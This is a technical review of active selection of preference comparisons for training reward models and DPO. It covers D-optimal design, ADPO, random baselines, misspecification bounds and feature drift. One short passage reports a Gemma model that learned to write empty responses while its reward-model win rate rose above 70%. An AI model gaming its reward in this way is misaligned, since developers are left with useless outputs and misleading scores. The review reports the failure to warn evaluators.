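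When raters give scores, Mukherjee and colleagues bound the largest squared prediction error at order d²/n, up to logarithmic factors. The square root of this bound, d/√n, matches the rate in ODPO. They report that Dope ranks answers with fewer mistakes than the baselines on existing question-answering problems.

With both methods, raters can work through the whole set without waiting for anyone to retrain a model, but neither method can use the answers to choose better questions.

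### Redesigning after every batch

Shen and colleagues choose pairs in rounds, using the small trained head on a frozen language model described earlier. Their features are the 64 outputs of the head's last hidden layer, which change whenever they retrain the head after a batch of labels.

They compared eight selection rules on equal terms, including the following.

| Rule | What it favours |
|---|---|
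| D-opt | The batch with the largest determinant of Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ |
| Past-aware D-opt | The same, with the information from earlier labels added to the matrix |
| det(XtX) | The batch with the largest determinant of Σ zzᵀ, ignoring predictions |
| Entropy | Pairs with a predicted preference closest to 50% |
| Maxdiff | Pairs with the largest predicted score gap |
| Coreset | A batch that yields nearly the same fitted model as the whole pool would |
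| BatchBALD | The batch whose answers are expected to reveal most about the weights of a Bayesian network |

Several of these rules require a search over sets of pairs. Shen and colleagues avoid the greedy loop described earlier with a shortcut based on gradients. They give every pair in the pool a weight w, which is 1 if the pair gets a label and 0 if it doesn't, and treat the determinant as a smooth function of these weights. They then approximate the function by a straight line around the point where all weights are 1, and take the pairs with the steepest slopes. For the D-opt rule the slope has a closed form. Writing M for the information matrix of the entire pool, it is

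∂ det M / ∂wᵢ = det M · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ.

The determinant is the same for every pair, so the rule reduces to picking the pairs with the largest p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z. This requires one matrix inversion and one pass over the pool, whereas the greedy rule needs a pass for every pair it picks.

The expression looks like the greedy gain, but the shortcut's matrix uses the information that raters would provide if they labelled everything, where the greedy rule uses the information collected so far. On the five-pair example from the first section, the shortcut scores A at 0.57, C at 0.52 and B at 0.33, so it picks A and C, as the greedy rule does.

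The shortcut can also choose a much worse batch than the greedy rule. Suppose θ is currently zero, λ = 1, and the pool holds 100 pairs with z = (0, 4) and five pairs with z = (1, 0). For a batch of five, the greedy rule takes four of the long differences and one short one, giving det H = 21.25. The shortcut gives each long difference a score of 4/401, or about 0.01, and each short one 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11. It therefore takes all five short ones, giving det H = 2.25. The slope measures how much information would be lost if one pair were removed from a fully labelled pool, and removing one of 100 identical pairs loses very little.

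Shen and colleagues select at most 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000, so the approximation point is far from any batch they could choose. Their good results suggest that real pools are less lopsided than this one. But they do not compare the shortcut with greedy selection, so it may miss some of the benefit of D-optimal design.

#### What they found

The experiments used three language models to produce the embeddings (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The test set had 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. Shen and colleagues measured how closely the trained model's ranking of the responses matched the ranking by the open reward model that had supplied the labels. They also recorded the reward of the response that the trained model ranked first. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

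D-opt and past-aware D-opt did best on both measures and varied least between seeds. Training was unstable with the other rules, and their variance was much higher. Shen and colleagues report these results as learning curves and do not quantify how many labels the better rules save.

The det(XtX) rule uses the same features and the same kind of criterion as D-opt, and differs only in omitting p(1 − p). It did worse than D-opt, which suggests that predictions from a partly trained model are already good enough to be worth using. ODPO and Dope cannot use them because they choose all their comparisons in advance.

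A small example with two-dimensional inputs shows how the rules differ. The true reward had two peaks, and a small network learned it over four rounds of 200 comparisons each. D-opt chose varied points and often compared several of them with the same anchor point. Entropy selection chose points with similar scores. Maxdiff compared extreme points with many others, which explored the space, but the answers were predictable.

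#### Batch size

Small batches performed better than large ones for both D-optimal rules and all three language models, and they also made the results more stable. Collecting 10,000 labels takes 80 rounds of retraining with the smallest batch size (125 pairs) and 10 rounds with the largest (1,000 pairs).

It isn't clear why small batches help, because the experiment changes three things at once. When retraining is more frequent, the predictions p and the features are more recent, and the shortcut has fewer chances to fill a batch with pairs that duplicate each other.

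None of the other rules showed a clear trend with batch size, although det(XtX) also benefits from newer features and entropy selection from newer predictions. So it seems that neither newer features nor newer predictions are enough on their own, or that noise in the other rules' results hides the effect. A better test of whether features go stale would retrain the head as often as before but keep choosing pairs with the features from an early round.

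Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This gave about 25 million possible pairs per round, from which they drew 20,000 at random as candidates. Allowing cross-prompt comparisons improved all the rules, and the entropy rule improved the most. Doubling the number of prompts per round to 1,000 made little difference.

### Designing comparisons for the language model itself

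Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Its implicit score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing that response and the starting model's, where β is a constant. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies last-layer design to DPO in a method called ADPO.

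They assume that the model's probability of writing response y to prompt x is proportional to exp(φ(x, y)·θ), where φ is the last-layer representation and θ the final weights. The predicted preference is then

p = σ(β(z·θ − b)),

where b is the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the starting model. The information matrix is the same as for a reward model, except for a factor β² and the offset b in the predictions. The offset changes which pairs count as near-ties. A pair is uncertain when the trained model's relative preference between the two responses is the same as the starting model's. Before any training this holds for every pair, so all the predictions are 50% and the first choices depend only on z.

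ADPO then applies the greedy rule from the first section, with two changes that make it faster. It refits θ to the labels collected so far only after 2, 4, 8, 16 labels and so on, rather than before each choice, so collecting 1,000 labels requires nine fits. It also looks for the best pair among 256 random candidates instead of the whole pool. The refitting schedule is quite different from that of Shen and colleagues. Because θ is not refit during the second half of a 1,024-label run, ADPO's predictions do not change over that period, although H⁻¹ does.

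A second version, ADPO+, is for developers who already have the labels but lack the resources to train on all of them. It fits θ once to the full dataset and uses the resulting predictions throughout to pick a subset for training.

Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in a pair's predicted log-odds is of order d/√n after n labels, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes the exponential form above, bounded features and weights, and a sufficiently diverse pool. The pool has to be diverse because ADPO, unlike ODPO, labels each pair at most once. Because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, an error of ε in the log-odds changes the predicted probability by at most ε/4.

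The published algorithm keeps the feature vectors φ fixed throughout selection and refits only θ. Developers train the language model with DPO afterwards, on the finished set. The method therefore chooses data using the starting model's features, although training on that data will change them.

The exponential form is also an idealisation of a language model. It treats a response as one item with one feature vector, whereas a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has a separate last-layer vector for each. Each token's probability has its own normalising term, which depends on θ. These terms do not cancel in the difference between two responses' log-probabilities, so the log-odds are no longer linear in θ. Kveton and colleagues report that ADPO performs well both with policies that match the theory and with real language models. The result for real language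 models is more surprising, since the theorem does not cover them.

### Early gains and a late stall

A reward model may not need an accurate estimate of θ in every direction. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims to predict which response wins in every pair in the pool. For this goal, the interval around a score gap can be wide as long as it excludes zero.

The paper derives a design for this goal. If the true θ were known, the best proportions would minimise the largest value of

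zᵀH⁻¹z / (z·θ)²

over the pool. G-optimal design minimises only the numerator, so it works as hard on a pair with a gap of 1 as on one with a gap of 0.1. Suppose each of 100 pairs informs only about its own direction, 99 of them have a true gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. The paper's analysis implies that a rule based on prediction variance needs on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels to get all the signs right, because it divides them almost equally. A rule that stops asking about settled pairs needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

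The practical version is greedy and queries the pair with the largest value of c√(zᵀH⁻¹z) − |z·θ|. The first term is the half-width of the confidence interval around the pair's estimated gap, and the second is the size of that gap. A larger c gives a wider, more cautious interval.

This rule selects the pair whose sign is most in doubt, even when another pair's answer would do more to settle that sign. D-optimal design does not have this weakness. In the five-pair example from the first section, with c = 1, pair D has a standard deviation of 12 and an estimated gap of 6, which leaves a remainder of 6. Pair A has a standard deviation of 4 and no gap, so its remainder is 4. The rule selects D, although the model predicts the answer with 99.8% confidence and the answer therefore contributes little information. If the estimated gap stays the same, the rule then selects D again, because its remainder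 only falls to 4.3. Asking about C would have reduced the uncertainty about D far more.

#### Tests with recorded human labels

The experiments used frozen embeddings from the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with a linear head, so z really is fixed. The labels were human raters' choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and the curves average 50 runs with different training and test splits.

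The new rule had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Choosing near-ties (the paper's term is "uncertainty sampling") started slowly but ended close to the new rule.

The paper attributes the stall to D-optimal design being non-adaptive, meaning that it doesn't use the labels it collects. But the paper's formula for this baseline includes the slope of the sigmoid at the current estimate of θ, which depends on the labels. Both statements could be approximately true if the score gaps were small. For gaps between −1 and 1, the slope p(1 − p) varies only between 0.197 and 0.25, so the predictions have little influence on which pairs are chosen. A more general explanation for the stall is that the determinant gives equal weight to precision in every direction. Early on, nearly any direction is worth learning about. Later, the remaining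 mistakes are concentrated among pairs with small gaps, but D-optimal design keeps using labels on other pairs.

This result seems to conflict with that of Shen and colleagues, in which D-optimal rules stayed ahead and the near-tie rule did worse. The setups differ in ways that could matter. Shen and colleagues retrained a nonlinear head, took labels from a reward model and measured how well the trained model ranked 500 responses per prompt. A ranking measure depends on precision on score gaps of all sizes, while accuracy on recorded pairs depends only on the sign of each gap. Many of those pairs are also close, and raters disagree on them. Testing both sets of rules on both measures would be useful.

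A second test checked whether the reward models picked better responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, each trained head chose one, and two large open reward models scored the choices. The new rule beat all five baselines at three labelling budgets. Its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. So the stall does not do much harm in the test closest to how developers use a reward model.

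The paper also tested its first, design-based algorithm on artificial data, with 100 candidate pairs in 15 dimensions. Sixty pairs had large gaps, and the other 40 had very small ones and shared a single direction apart from the direction of θ. The algorithm settled more of the signs than any baseline at 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it chose almost only the 40 hard pairs. This shows that choosing near-ties can fail, but the pool's construction made this failure likely, and 100 to 200 labels per pair is far more than a reward-model developer would have.

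### Random selection as a rival

The most sceptical evidence comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They compared active and random selection in online DPO, where the language model being trained writes the candidate responses, so the pool changes during training. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters, using LoRA adapters, on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. Reward models and models of the GPT-5 family supplied the labels, and the judge that labelled a run was also used to measure how often the trained model beat its starting point.

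Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of task, judge and model, and active selection had the higher rate in the other 10. With Qwen2.5-7B on instruction-following and GPT-5 as the judge, random selection had a win rate of 54.7% against the starting model, compared with 49.0% for active selection. The averages come from only three seeds, and many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between seeds.

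On the harmlessness task, active selection seemed to help the smallest Gemma model, which sometimes collapsed under random selection. With one of the judges, the model's average score on standard benchmarks fell by 12.4 percentage points with random selection and by 0.4 with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings. But on instruction-following with the same judge, a Llama model's average score fell by 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random selection.

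#### How far this carries over to last-layer design

The rule in these experiments first picks the prompts for which the model's own responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It does not use last-layer features. Other things being equal, the second step selects nearly the opposite of what D-optimal design would, because a large score gap makes p(1 − p) small. The second step resembles the Maxdiff rule, which did worse than D-opt when Shen and colleagues tested it. The first step differs from Shen and colleagues' Entropy rule, which uses the uncertainty of the preference, not of the text. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and that methods based on diversity might behave differently.

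One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took with random selection. Most of the difference comes from generating candidates and running the model again to score them. This comparison only partly applies to last-layer design on a frozen backbone, which also needs candidates and their embeddings but then selects queries with a small matrix calculation.

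Whether the overhead matters depends on the price of labels. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. This is a lot when a reward model does the labelling for almost nothing. But Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a single human-labelled pair costs $1.30, more than six times as much, so with human raters a cycle that saved even one label would cover the overhead.

The more general lesson that random selection is a strong baseline does seem to apply to last-layer design. To see why, suppose the feature differences in a pool follow a normal distribution and all the predictions are close to 50%. Rescaling the features does not change how the determinant ranks designs, so we can assume the differences have equal variance in every direction. The best batch then consists of the longest differences. In 64 dimensions, the longest 500 of 20,000 differences carry about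 46% more information per label than random ones, which would save about a third of the labels. In 4,096 dimensions the gain is only 5%, because nearly all the differences have nearly the same length.

Larger gains require a differently shaped pool, such as one with rare topics, outliers or many pairs with obvious answers. The odd list in the example by Mukherjee and colleagues is an extreme case. Oh and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that responses sampled from the current model are already varied and relevant, so a selection rule can add little. If that is right, design should help more with a pool collected from many sources than with fresh samples from a single model.

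### What simulated labels and frozen backbones leave untested

The design methods differ in how much of the model can change while they choose pairs.

| Method | Features | Do the features change during selection? | Does the rule use predictions p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO (Scheid and colleagues) | Embedding from a pretrained model | No | No |
| Dope (Mukherjee and colleagues) | A given vector for each answer | No | No |
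| D-opt (Shen and colleagues) | Last hidden layer of a trained head | Yes, after every batch | Yes |
| ADPO (Kveton and colleagues) | Last layer of the language model | No | Yes |
| Greedy rule (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*) | Embedding from frozen Gemma 2 | No | Yes |

None of these methods updates the backbone between choices. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* defends this as a way to keep "unstable feature distortion" from network updates out of its bounds. That is sensible for testing a theory, but many developers train the whole reward model and have to deal with the distortion. ADPO comes closest to testing the effect of this distortion, since it then trains the language model itself on the chosen pairs. A good final result there shows that the chosen pairs were useful, but not whether pairs chosen with updated features would have been better,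 or whether the advantage over random selection shrank as the features changed.

Even in the head-only case, Shen and colleagues don't test a design that uses features more than one batch old, because they recompute the features after every batch. With a frozen backbone, it would take little compute to compare their approach with a design that keeps using the features from the first round.

The labels are a separate concern, because Shen and colleagues used reward models as annotators. A reward model's scores are normally exactly linear in its own last-layer features. Those features belong to another network, but they may be similar enough to make the linear approximation look better than it would with people. Reward models also apply the same standard to every pair, whereas human raters differ in taste and attention. These differences matter particularly for design, because a rule that selects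 uncertain pairs will give raters the comparisons on which they are most likely to disagree or guess.

Simulated labels also hide a difficulty with comparisons across prompts. A reward model can score a poem and a tax explanation separately, and the higher score determines the label, but a person may have no idea how to compare the two. Shen and colleagues point out that such comparisons make sense only if people judge responses to all prompts on a single scale. The gain they found from comparing across prompts therefore depends on an assumption that their simulated annotators satisfy automatically.

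Recorded human labels avoid some of these problems but limit the queries a method can make. Each pair in Anthropic's data has one fixed answer, so repeating a query adds no information. The pool also contains only pairs that were already collected, typically with two responses per prompt, whereas an active method would normally choose among many.

Using the same judge for labelling and evaluation can hide failure. In one run by Oh and colleagues, a Gemma model trained on labels from a reward model wrote shorter and shorter responses until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. Meanwhile, its win rate according to that reward model rose from 50% to more than 70%.

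## When the reward is not linear in the embedding

With a frozen backbone and a linear head, the features don't change after the pairs are chosen. Most of the theory above also assumes that some θ reproduces people's preferences perfectly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, for example, proves its guarantees for a "realizable" setting, in which such a θ exists. Otherwise, the linear model is misspecified, and some of its errors remain however many labels a developer collects.

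### The error that labels cannot remove

Let r*(x, y) be the true reward, meaning the score that would make the Bradley–Terry formula give the right preference probabilities. The size of the misspecification is

ε = the smallest value, over all θ, of the largest |r*(x, y) − φ(x, y)·θ| in the pool.

ε measures how far people's preferences are from the best score the final linear step could compute from these features. The errors for two responses can have opposite signs, so the error in a score gap can reach 2ε. Let η be the largest error in a score gap under the best θ.

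The fitted model's error in a score gap then has two sources. Rater noise adds variance to the estimate of θ, and this variance shrinks as more labels are collected. The misfit η biases the estimate away from the best θ, and labelling more pairs in the same proportions does not change this bias.

### How far a design can amplify the misfit

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) worked out the size of this pull in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*. Suppose that each query returns the true value of one item in the pool, without noise, and that every value is within η of z·θ. Take a design π whose largest variance zᵀV⁻¹z is at most 2d, which is twice the Kiefer–Wolfowitz optimum. Such a design exists with at most 4d log log d + 16 distinct items. A least-squares fit, weighted by π, then predicts every item in the pool to within

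η(1 + √(2d)).

With an exactly G-optimal design the factor is 1 + √d.

To prove the bound, let Δ(z) be the misfit of item z. The fitted θ differs from the best θ by V⁻¹ Σ π(z)Δ(z)z, so the prediction for an item z′ shifts by Σ π(z)Δ(z) z′ᵀV⁻¹z. Each |Δ(z)| is at most η, and the weighted average of |z′ᵀV⁻¹z| is at most its root mean square, √(z′ᵀV⁻¹z′). The design keeps this root mean square below √(2d), so the prediction shifts by at most η√(2d). The remaining η in the bound accounts for the misfit of z′ itself.

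For a 64-entry embedding, the factor is about 12 and the design needs at most 381 distinct pairs. For a 4,096-entry embedding, the factor is about 92 and the limit is about 34,700 distinct pairs, more than most labelling budgets. If η were 0.1, the guarantee for the larger embedding would allow an error of about 9 in a score gap, which is too loose to be useful.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for any δ > η there are feature vectors for which every method needs at least

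½ exp((d − 1)η² / (8δ²))

queries to find an item within δ of the best one. At d = 4,096 this comes to 390 million queries for δ = 5η, but only 84 for δ = 10η. So the theory rules out errors close to η and permits errors of about 92η, and leaves the range between them largely open.

The lower bound comes from a pool whose feature vectors are nearly perpendicular. One item has a reward of δ and all the others have zero. Setting θ to δ times the winner's feature vector gives the winner its correct score and everything else a score near zero, so the reward is almost linear. But a query about any other item reveals nothing about which of the remaining items wins. With 20,000 items in 4,096 dimensions, the winner's reward can be about 7η, and finding the winner takes about 10,000 queries. In 64 dimensions, with a pool of the same size, the winner's reward can't be larger than η. For a reward model,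 the winner would be an excellent response whose quality shows in the embedding only in a way that no other response shares.

Whether the amplification matters depends on how developers use the reward model. Lattimore and colleagues note that if the labelled pairs and the test pairs are both random draws from the same pool, the average squared error is of order d/n + η², so d does not multiply the misfit. Accuracy on held-out pairs is also an average of this kind. But training a language model against the reward pushes it toward the highest-scoring responses, which tend to be where the reward model overestimates most, so the largest error is more relevant in that case.

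The worst case also requires the misfits to line up with the design. If they were independent random numbers of size η, and the design spread its labels equally over m distinct pairs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift in a prediction would be at most η√(d/m). With 10,000 distinct pairs in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.64η, so the misfit is not amplified. Labelling a pair repeatedly averages out rater noise but not misfit. This favours ADPO, which labels each pair at most once, over ODPO, which may send one pair to several raters.

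#### From scores to choices

Lattimore and colleagues assume that a query returns a number. Raters return choices, but the argument still works. With many labels, logistic regression settles on the θ̂ that satisfies

Σ π(z) [σ(g(z)) − σ(z·θ̂)] z = 0,

where g(z) is the true score gap. The bracket equals the gap's error, g(z) − z·θ̂, times the sigmoid's average slope between the two values. Carrying that slope through the proof changes the amplification from √d to √(d/(4s)), where s is the smallest slope in the pool. If all true and fitted gaps lie between −2 and 2, this adds a factor of 1.5. If they reach 4, it adds a factor of 3.8. So √d survives, with a worse constant where the answers are predictable. The calculation covers only the limit of many labels and a design that does not depend on the answers.

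With binary answers, we can also compare misfit with noise. As the first section showed, no design can bring the largest standard deviation of a score gap below 2√(d/n). The worst-case shift from misfit is about η√d when the slopes are near 1/4. Both contain √d, so they are equal at n = 4/η² labels for any embedding dimension, which is 400 labels when η = 0.1. Beyond that point, a developer concerned with the worst case gains more from better features than from more labels.

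### The answer depends on which pairs were asked

Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica 50(1), 1982) gives the general theory of fitting a wrong model. The maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted, and the standard significance tests are invalid.

For preference data, the equation above gives the limit θ̂, and it contains the design π. If the linear model is right, the bracket is zero for every pair at the true θ, and π makes no difference. Otherwise, changing π generally changes θ̂. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves the corresponding result for ordinary linear regression, that the fitted slopes depend on where the data lie if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II*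 (2016), uses this to define a well-specified model for any kind of regression, and adds that in practice there are only degrees of misspecification.

A small example shows how much the design can matter. Suppose the embedding has a single entry, which tracks length. Each pair compares a bare answer (feature 0) with a longer one (feature 1, 2 or 4). The true rewards for features 0, 1, 2 and 4 are 0, 0.8, 1.0 and −0.4, so some detail helps and padding hurts. In a pool of 100 pairs, the longer answer has feature 1 in 60 pairs, 2 in 30 and 4 in 10. The table shows the predicted chance that a rater prefers the longer answer after a very large number of labels.

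| Which pairs get labels | Fitted θ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True preference) | – | 69% | 73% | 40% |
| Only feature 4 (D-optimal) | −0.10 | 48% | 45% | 40% |
| Random draws from the pool | 0.26 | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| Only feature 1 | 0.80 | 69% | 83% | 96% |

The D-optimal design labels only the pairs with the longest answers, because each carries almost four times as much information about θ as any other pair. The fitted model predicts people's preferences perfectly on those pairs but wrongly on the other 90. After 100 labels, the standard deviation of θ computed from H⁻¹ is 0.05 under the D-optimal design and 0.12 under random selection, so the error bars are smaller for the design with the worse predictions.

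Labelling only the shortest differences fails in the opposite direction. The model again fits its labels perfectly but predicts that almost everyone likes padding. Buja and colleagues point out that misspecification is harder to see over a narrow range, because almost any curve looks straight close up. Lattimore and colleagues construct a similar failure for LinUCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible reward. LinUCB spends half its rounds on options with tiny features, where the misfit reverses the signs of the rewards. When it is then offered an option with large features and a true reward of 0.5, it estimates the reward at about −0.5 and never picks it. Their correction widens the confidence intervals, but it requires knowing the size of the misfit in advance.

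None of the three designs in the table leads to a good language model. The best answer has a true reward of 1.0, but a model trained against the D-optimal fit would write the bare answer, which has a reward of 0. A model trained against either of the other fits would write the longest answer, which has a reward of −0.4. Random selection predicts far more pairs correctly than the D-optimal design here but gives a worse result under optimisation, because it leaves the largest error at the end of the range that training pushes the model towards.

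Misspecification also undermines the covariance formula on which the designs rely. Buja and colleagues recommend the "sandwich" estimator, which for logistic regression is

H⁻¹ [Σ (c − p)² zzᵀ] H⁻¹.

In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the sandwich standard errors of the slopes ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the conventional ones. Developers can compute H before labelling, but not the middle term of the sandwich, because it contains the raters' answers c.

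### The case for spreading the queries

Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, considered an experimenter who fits a straight line over the range from −1 to 1 when the truth is a quadratic. If the measurement points are symmetric around the centre and c is their mean squared distance from it, the average squared error, in units of the noise variance divided by the number of measurements N, is

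1 + 1/(3c) + α² [(c − 1/3)² + 4/45].

The first two terms are variance, and the last is squared bias. Here α is the curvature divided by σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Minimising variance alone means making c as large as possible. Minimising bias alone gives a root mean square distance √c of 0.58, which is the spread of a uniform distribution over the range. Box and Draper expected a sensible experimenter to choose a model for which variance and bias contribute about equally, in which case the best √c is 0.62. When variance contributes four times as much as bias, the best √c is only 0.72. They concluded that it might be better to ignore sampling noise than bias if one had to ignore either.

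Their formula also gives the average squared error from measuring only at the two ends, where √c is 1. When the two contributions are equal at the optimum, α is 4.49, and the error is 12.1 at the ends and 3.7 at the best spread. The ends beat a uniform spread only if α is below about 1.2. Since α grows with √N, the case for spreading gets stronger as the labelling budget grows.

Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, compares designs for fitting a straight line over 40 evenly spaced points. Placing half the measurements at each end gives a variance of 54, compared with 80 for a uniform design, but makes the worst-case squared bias 20 times as large. He also proves that minimising a weighted sum of variance and worst-case bias gives the full range of optimal trade-offs as the weights vary. A developer could therefore set a limit on bias and look for the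 design with the lowest variance within that limit.

The trade-off can disappear, as in Wiens's example of a line forced through the origin and measured at −1, 0 and 1, where every symmetric design has the same worst-case bias. Comparing responses also gives a regression through the origin, because swapping the two responses turns z into −z. But Wiens's example has only one nonzero distance from the origin, and the trade-off returns when a pool has several, like the one in the table.

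In thousands of dimensions, no query budget is large enough to cover the embedding space evenly, so the practical counterpart of a uniform design is random selection from the pool. This is another reason to expect random selection to do well on average accuracy. The case for using optimal design on varied pools is also less clear, because outliers and rare topics give a design more precision to gain but make a linear score less likely to fit across the wider range.

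One can also correct for the design after collecting the labels. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) argues against the focus on bias, because weighted least squares makes the bias negligible next to the variance. For preference data, the corresponding correction weights each label by the pair's share of the pool divided by its share of the design. In the length example, a design that gives 20%, 20% and 60% of its labels to features 1, 2 and 4 would use weights of 3, 1.5 and 0.17, and the fit would converge to 0.26, as with random selection. The large weights make the estimate noisier, so some of the precision gained from the design is lost. Every pair also needs some chance of selection, so reweighting cannot correct a D-optimal design that gives most of the pool no labels. Reweighting also does not reduce the misfit of the best linear score itself.

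### How linear are preferences in practice?

Shen and colleagues add a small nonlinear head because the reward may not be linear in the language model's original embedding. The *RewardUQ* results described earlier suggest that this caution is justified, since frozen-backbone methods fell behind when they started from general-purpose models. The departure from linearity is probably substantial for general-purpose embeddings and modest for reward-tuned ones.

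The evidence is indirect, though. A linear head with thousands of weights can also perform worse because too few labels leave its weights noisy, even if the reward is linear in the embedding. A good average score is also weak evidence about the largest error, which is the quantity in the √d bound.

The usual defence of last-layer design is that good pretrained embeddings make ε small, as Shen and colleagues conjecture. But guaranteeing score gaps to within 0.5, even with the exactly optimal design and linear feedback, would require η below 0.008 in 4,096 dimensions, or below 0.06 in 64. No embedding is likely to meet the first condition. The second is more plausible, but a 64-entry embedding can express fewer reward functions, so its η is probably larger. A better defence is that the worst case requires misfits matched to the design, and real ones may be closer to random. The length example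 gives reason to doubt this, because preferences for length, tone or formatting are probably nonlinear in systematic ways, and designs tend to select the extremes of such features.

Developers could test this by reserving a fairly small number of labels for randomly chosen pairs. If the linear model is right, a head fitted to the designed labels should also predict the random ones. In the length example, about 20 random labels at feature 1 would show that the D-optimal fit is wrong, since raters choose the longer answer 69% of the time instead of the predicted 48%. More labels from the D-optimal design would never show this. Box and Draper made this kind of check a requirement, preferring, among the designs with the lowest overall error, those most likely to reveal that the model was wrong.

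Small misfits are much harder to detect. When the preference probability is near 50%, telling the true reward gap from one that is off by η takes about 16/η² labels at two standard deviations, even if we know exactly which error to look for. Detecting an error of 0.5 therefore takes about 64 labels, and detecting an error of 0.1 takes about 1,600. In the worst case, though, an error of 0.1 starts to exceed the noise after only 400 labels.

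Large existing datasets could help separate misfit from rater noise. With the roughly 26 million preference pairs that Skywork used, the error from rater noise in a linear head of 4,096 weights could be as low as 0.025 per score gap. If a fully trained reward model still beat the linear head by a clear margin, the cause would be misfit in the frozen features. The comparison should include the responses that each model ranks highest among many candidates, since misfit can be large there even when it is small on average.

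## How retraining on the chosen comparisons changes the embeddings

When a frozen embedding fits people's preferences badly, the obvious remedy is to train the backbone too. *DiT-Reward* (2026) turns the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into a reward model for images. Training the whole network raised accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 percentage points over training only a head of about 10 million weights on a frozen backbone. But training the backbone also changes the embeddings used to choose the pairs, whereas theorems such as those in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* assume that each embedding z is fixed.

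### What counts as feature drift

Feature drift is the change in the feature difference of a fixed pair of responses when developers retrain the reward model. If the feature difference was z_old when the pair was selected and is z_new after retraining, the drift is z_new − z_old.

Retraining also changes θ, and with it every predicted p, even when the backbone is frozen. The pool changes too if developers are training the language model that writes the responses. New responses bring new embeddings, but an old response keeps its embedding as long as the reward model stays the same. Drift changes the embedding of the same text.

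The scores alone are not enough to determine how much of a change comes from θ and how much from the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix Q leaves every score unchanged if θ changes to compensate. For example, the embeddings could double while θ halves. Some of the drift in any retrained model may therefore be only a change of coordinates, which does not harm a design.

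### One gradient step

Suppose a rater has just labelled pair i. One step of gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes the answer more likely. For the head, this gives

Δθ = γ(c − p) z_i,

where γ is the step size. For the weights w below the head, let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of z_i with respect to w, with one row per feature and one column per weight. The score gap is z_i·θ, so its derivative with respect to w is J_iᵀθ, which is the vector u from the discussion of gradient features. The step is

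Δw = γ(c − p) J_iᵀθ.

Every response passes through the same lower weights, so this step also moves the embeddings of pairs that nobody has labelled. For another pair j, to first order in γ,

Δz_j = γ(c − p) J_j J_iᵀθ.

The product J_j J_iᵀ is large when the embeddings of pairs i and j depend on the weights in similar ways, so training on a label mostly changes the embeddings of pairs whose gradients resemble those of the labelled pair. After a small step on a batch, the drift of pair j is the sum of the drifts caused by each labelled pair in the batch. The choice of queries therefore affects how the embeddings change.

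A label's gradient on the embeddings is proportional to c − p, the label minus the predicted probability. If p is right, c − p is zero on average and its square averages p(1 − p), the factor that D-optimal design favours. The size of c − p is always 0.5 for an exact tie and nearly always 0.02 for a 98% pair. Other things being equal, a D-optimal batch should therefore move the embeddings more than a random batch of the same size.

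The five pairs from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose the layer below the head multiplies a two-entry input v by a matrix W, which starts as the identity, so that z equals v at first. For a linear layer like this one, the formula simplifies to

Δz_j = γ(c − p)(v_i·v_j) θ.

Each embedding moves along θ by an amount that depends on how closely the pair's input matches the labelled pair's input. Take θ = (0.5, 0) and γ = 0.1, and suppose a rater prefers the first response in pair A. Pair A moves from (0, 4) to (0.4, 4), and pair B, which has a similar input, moves from (1, 3) to (1.3, 3). Pairs C and D don't move because their inputs are perpendicular to A's.

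The score gap of any pair j changes through both the head and the features:

Δ(z_j·θ) = γ(c − p)(z_i·z_j + u_i·u_j).

For pair A, the gap rises from 0 to 1, with 0.8 of the increase coming from the head and 0.2 from the features. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the head term in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by holding the embeddings fixed. They note in a footnote that letting the embeddings change adds further terms, which depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret.

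Razin and colleagues train all the weights in their experiments. Their reward models with a linear head learned from a few hand-written responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then ranked paraphrases of those responses with perfect accuracy. The researchers conclude that the extra terms do not undo the mechanism they describe. That seems fair for a task this easy, but accuracy doesn't show how far the embeddings moved.

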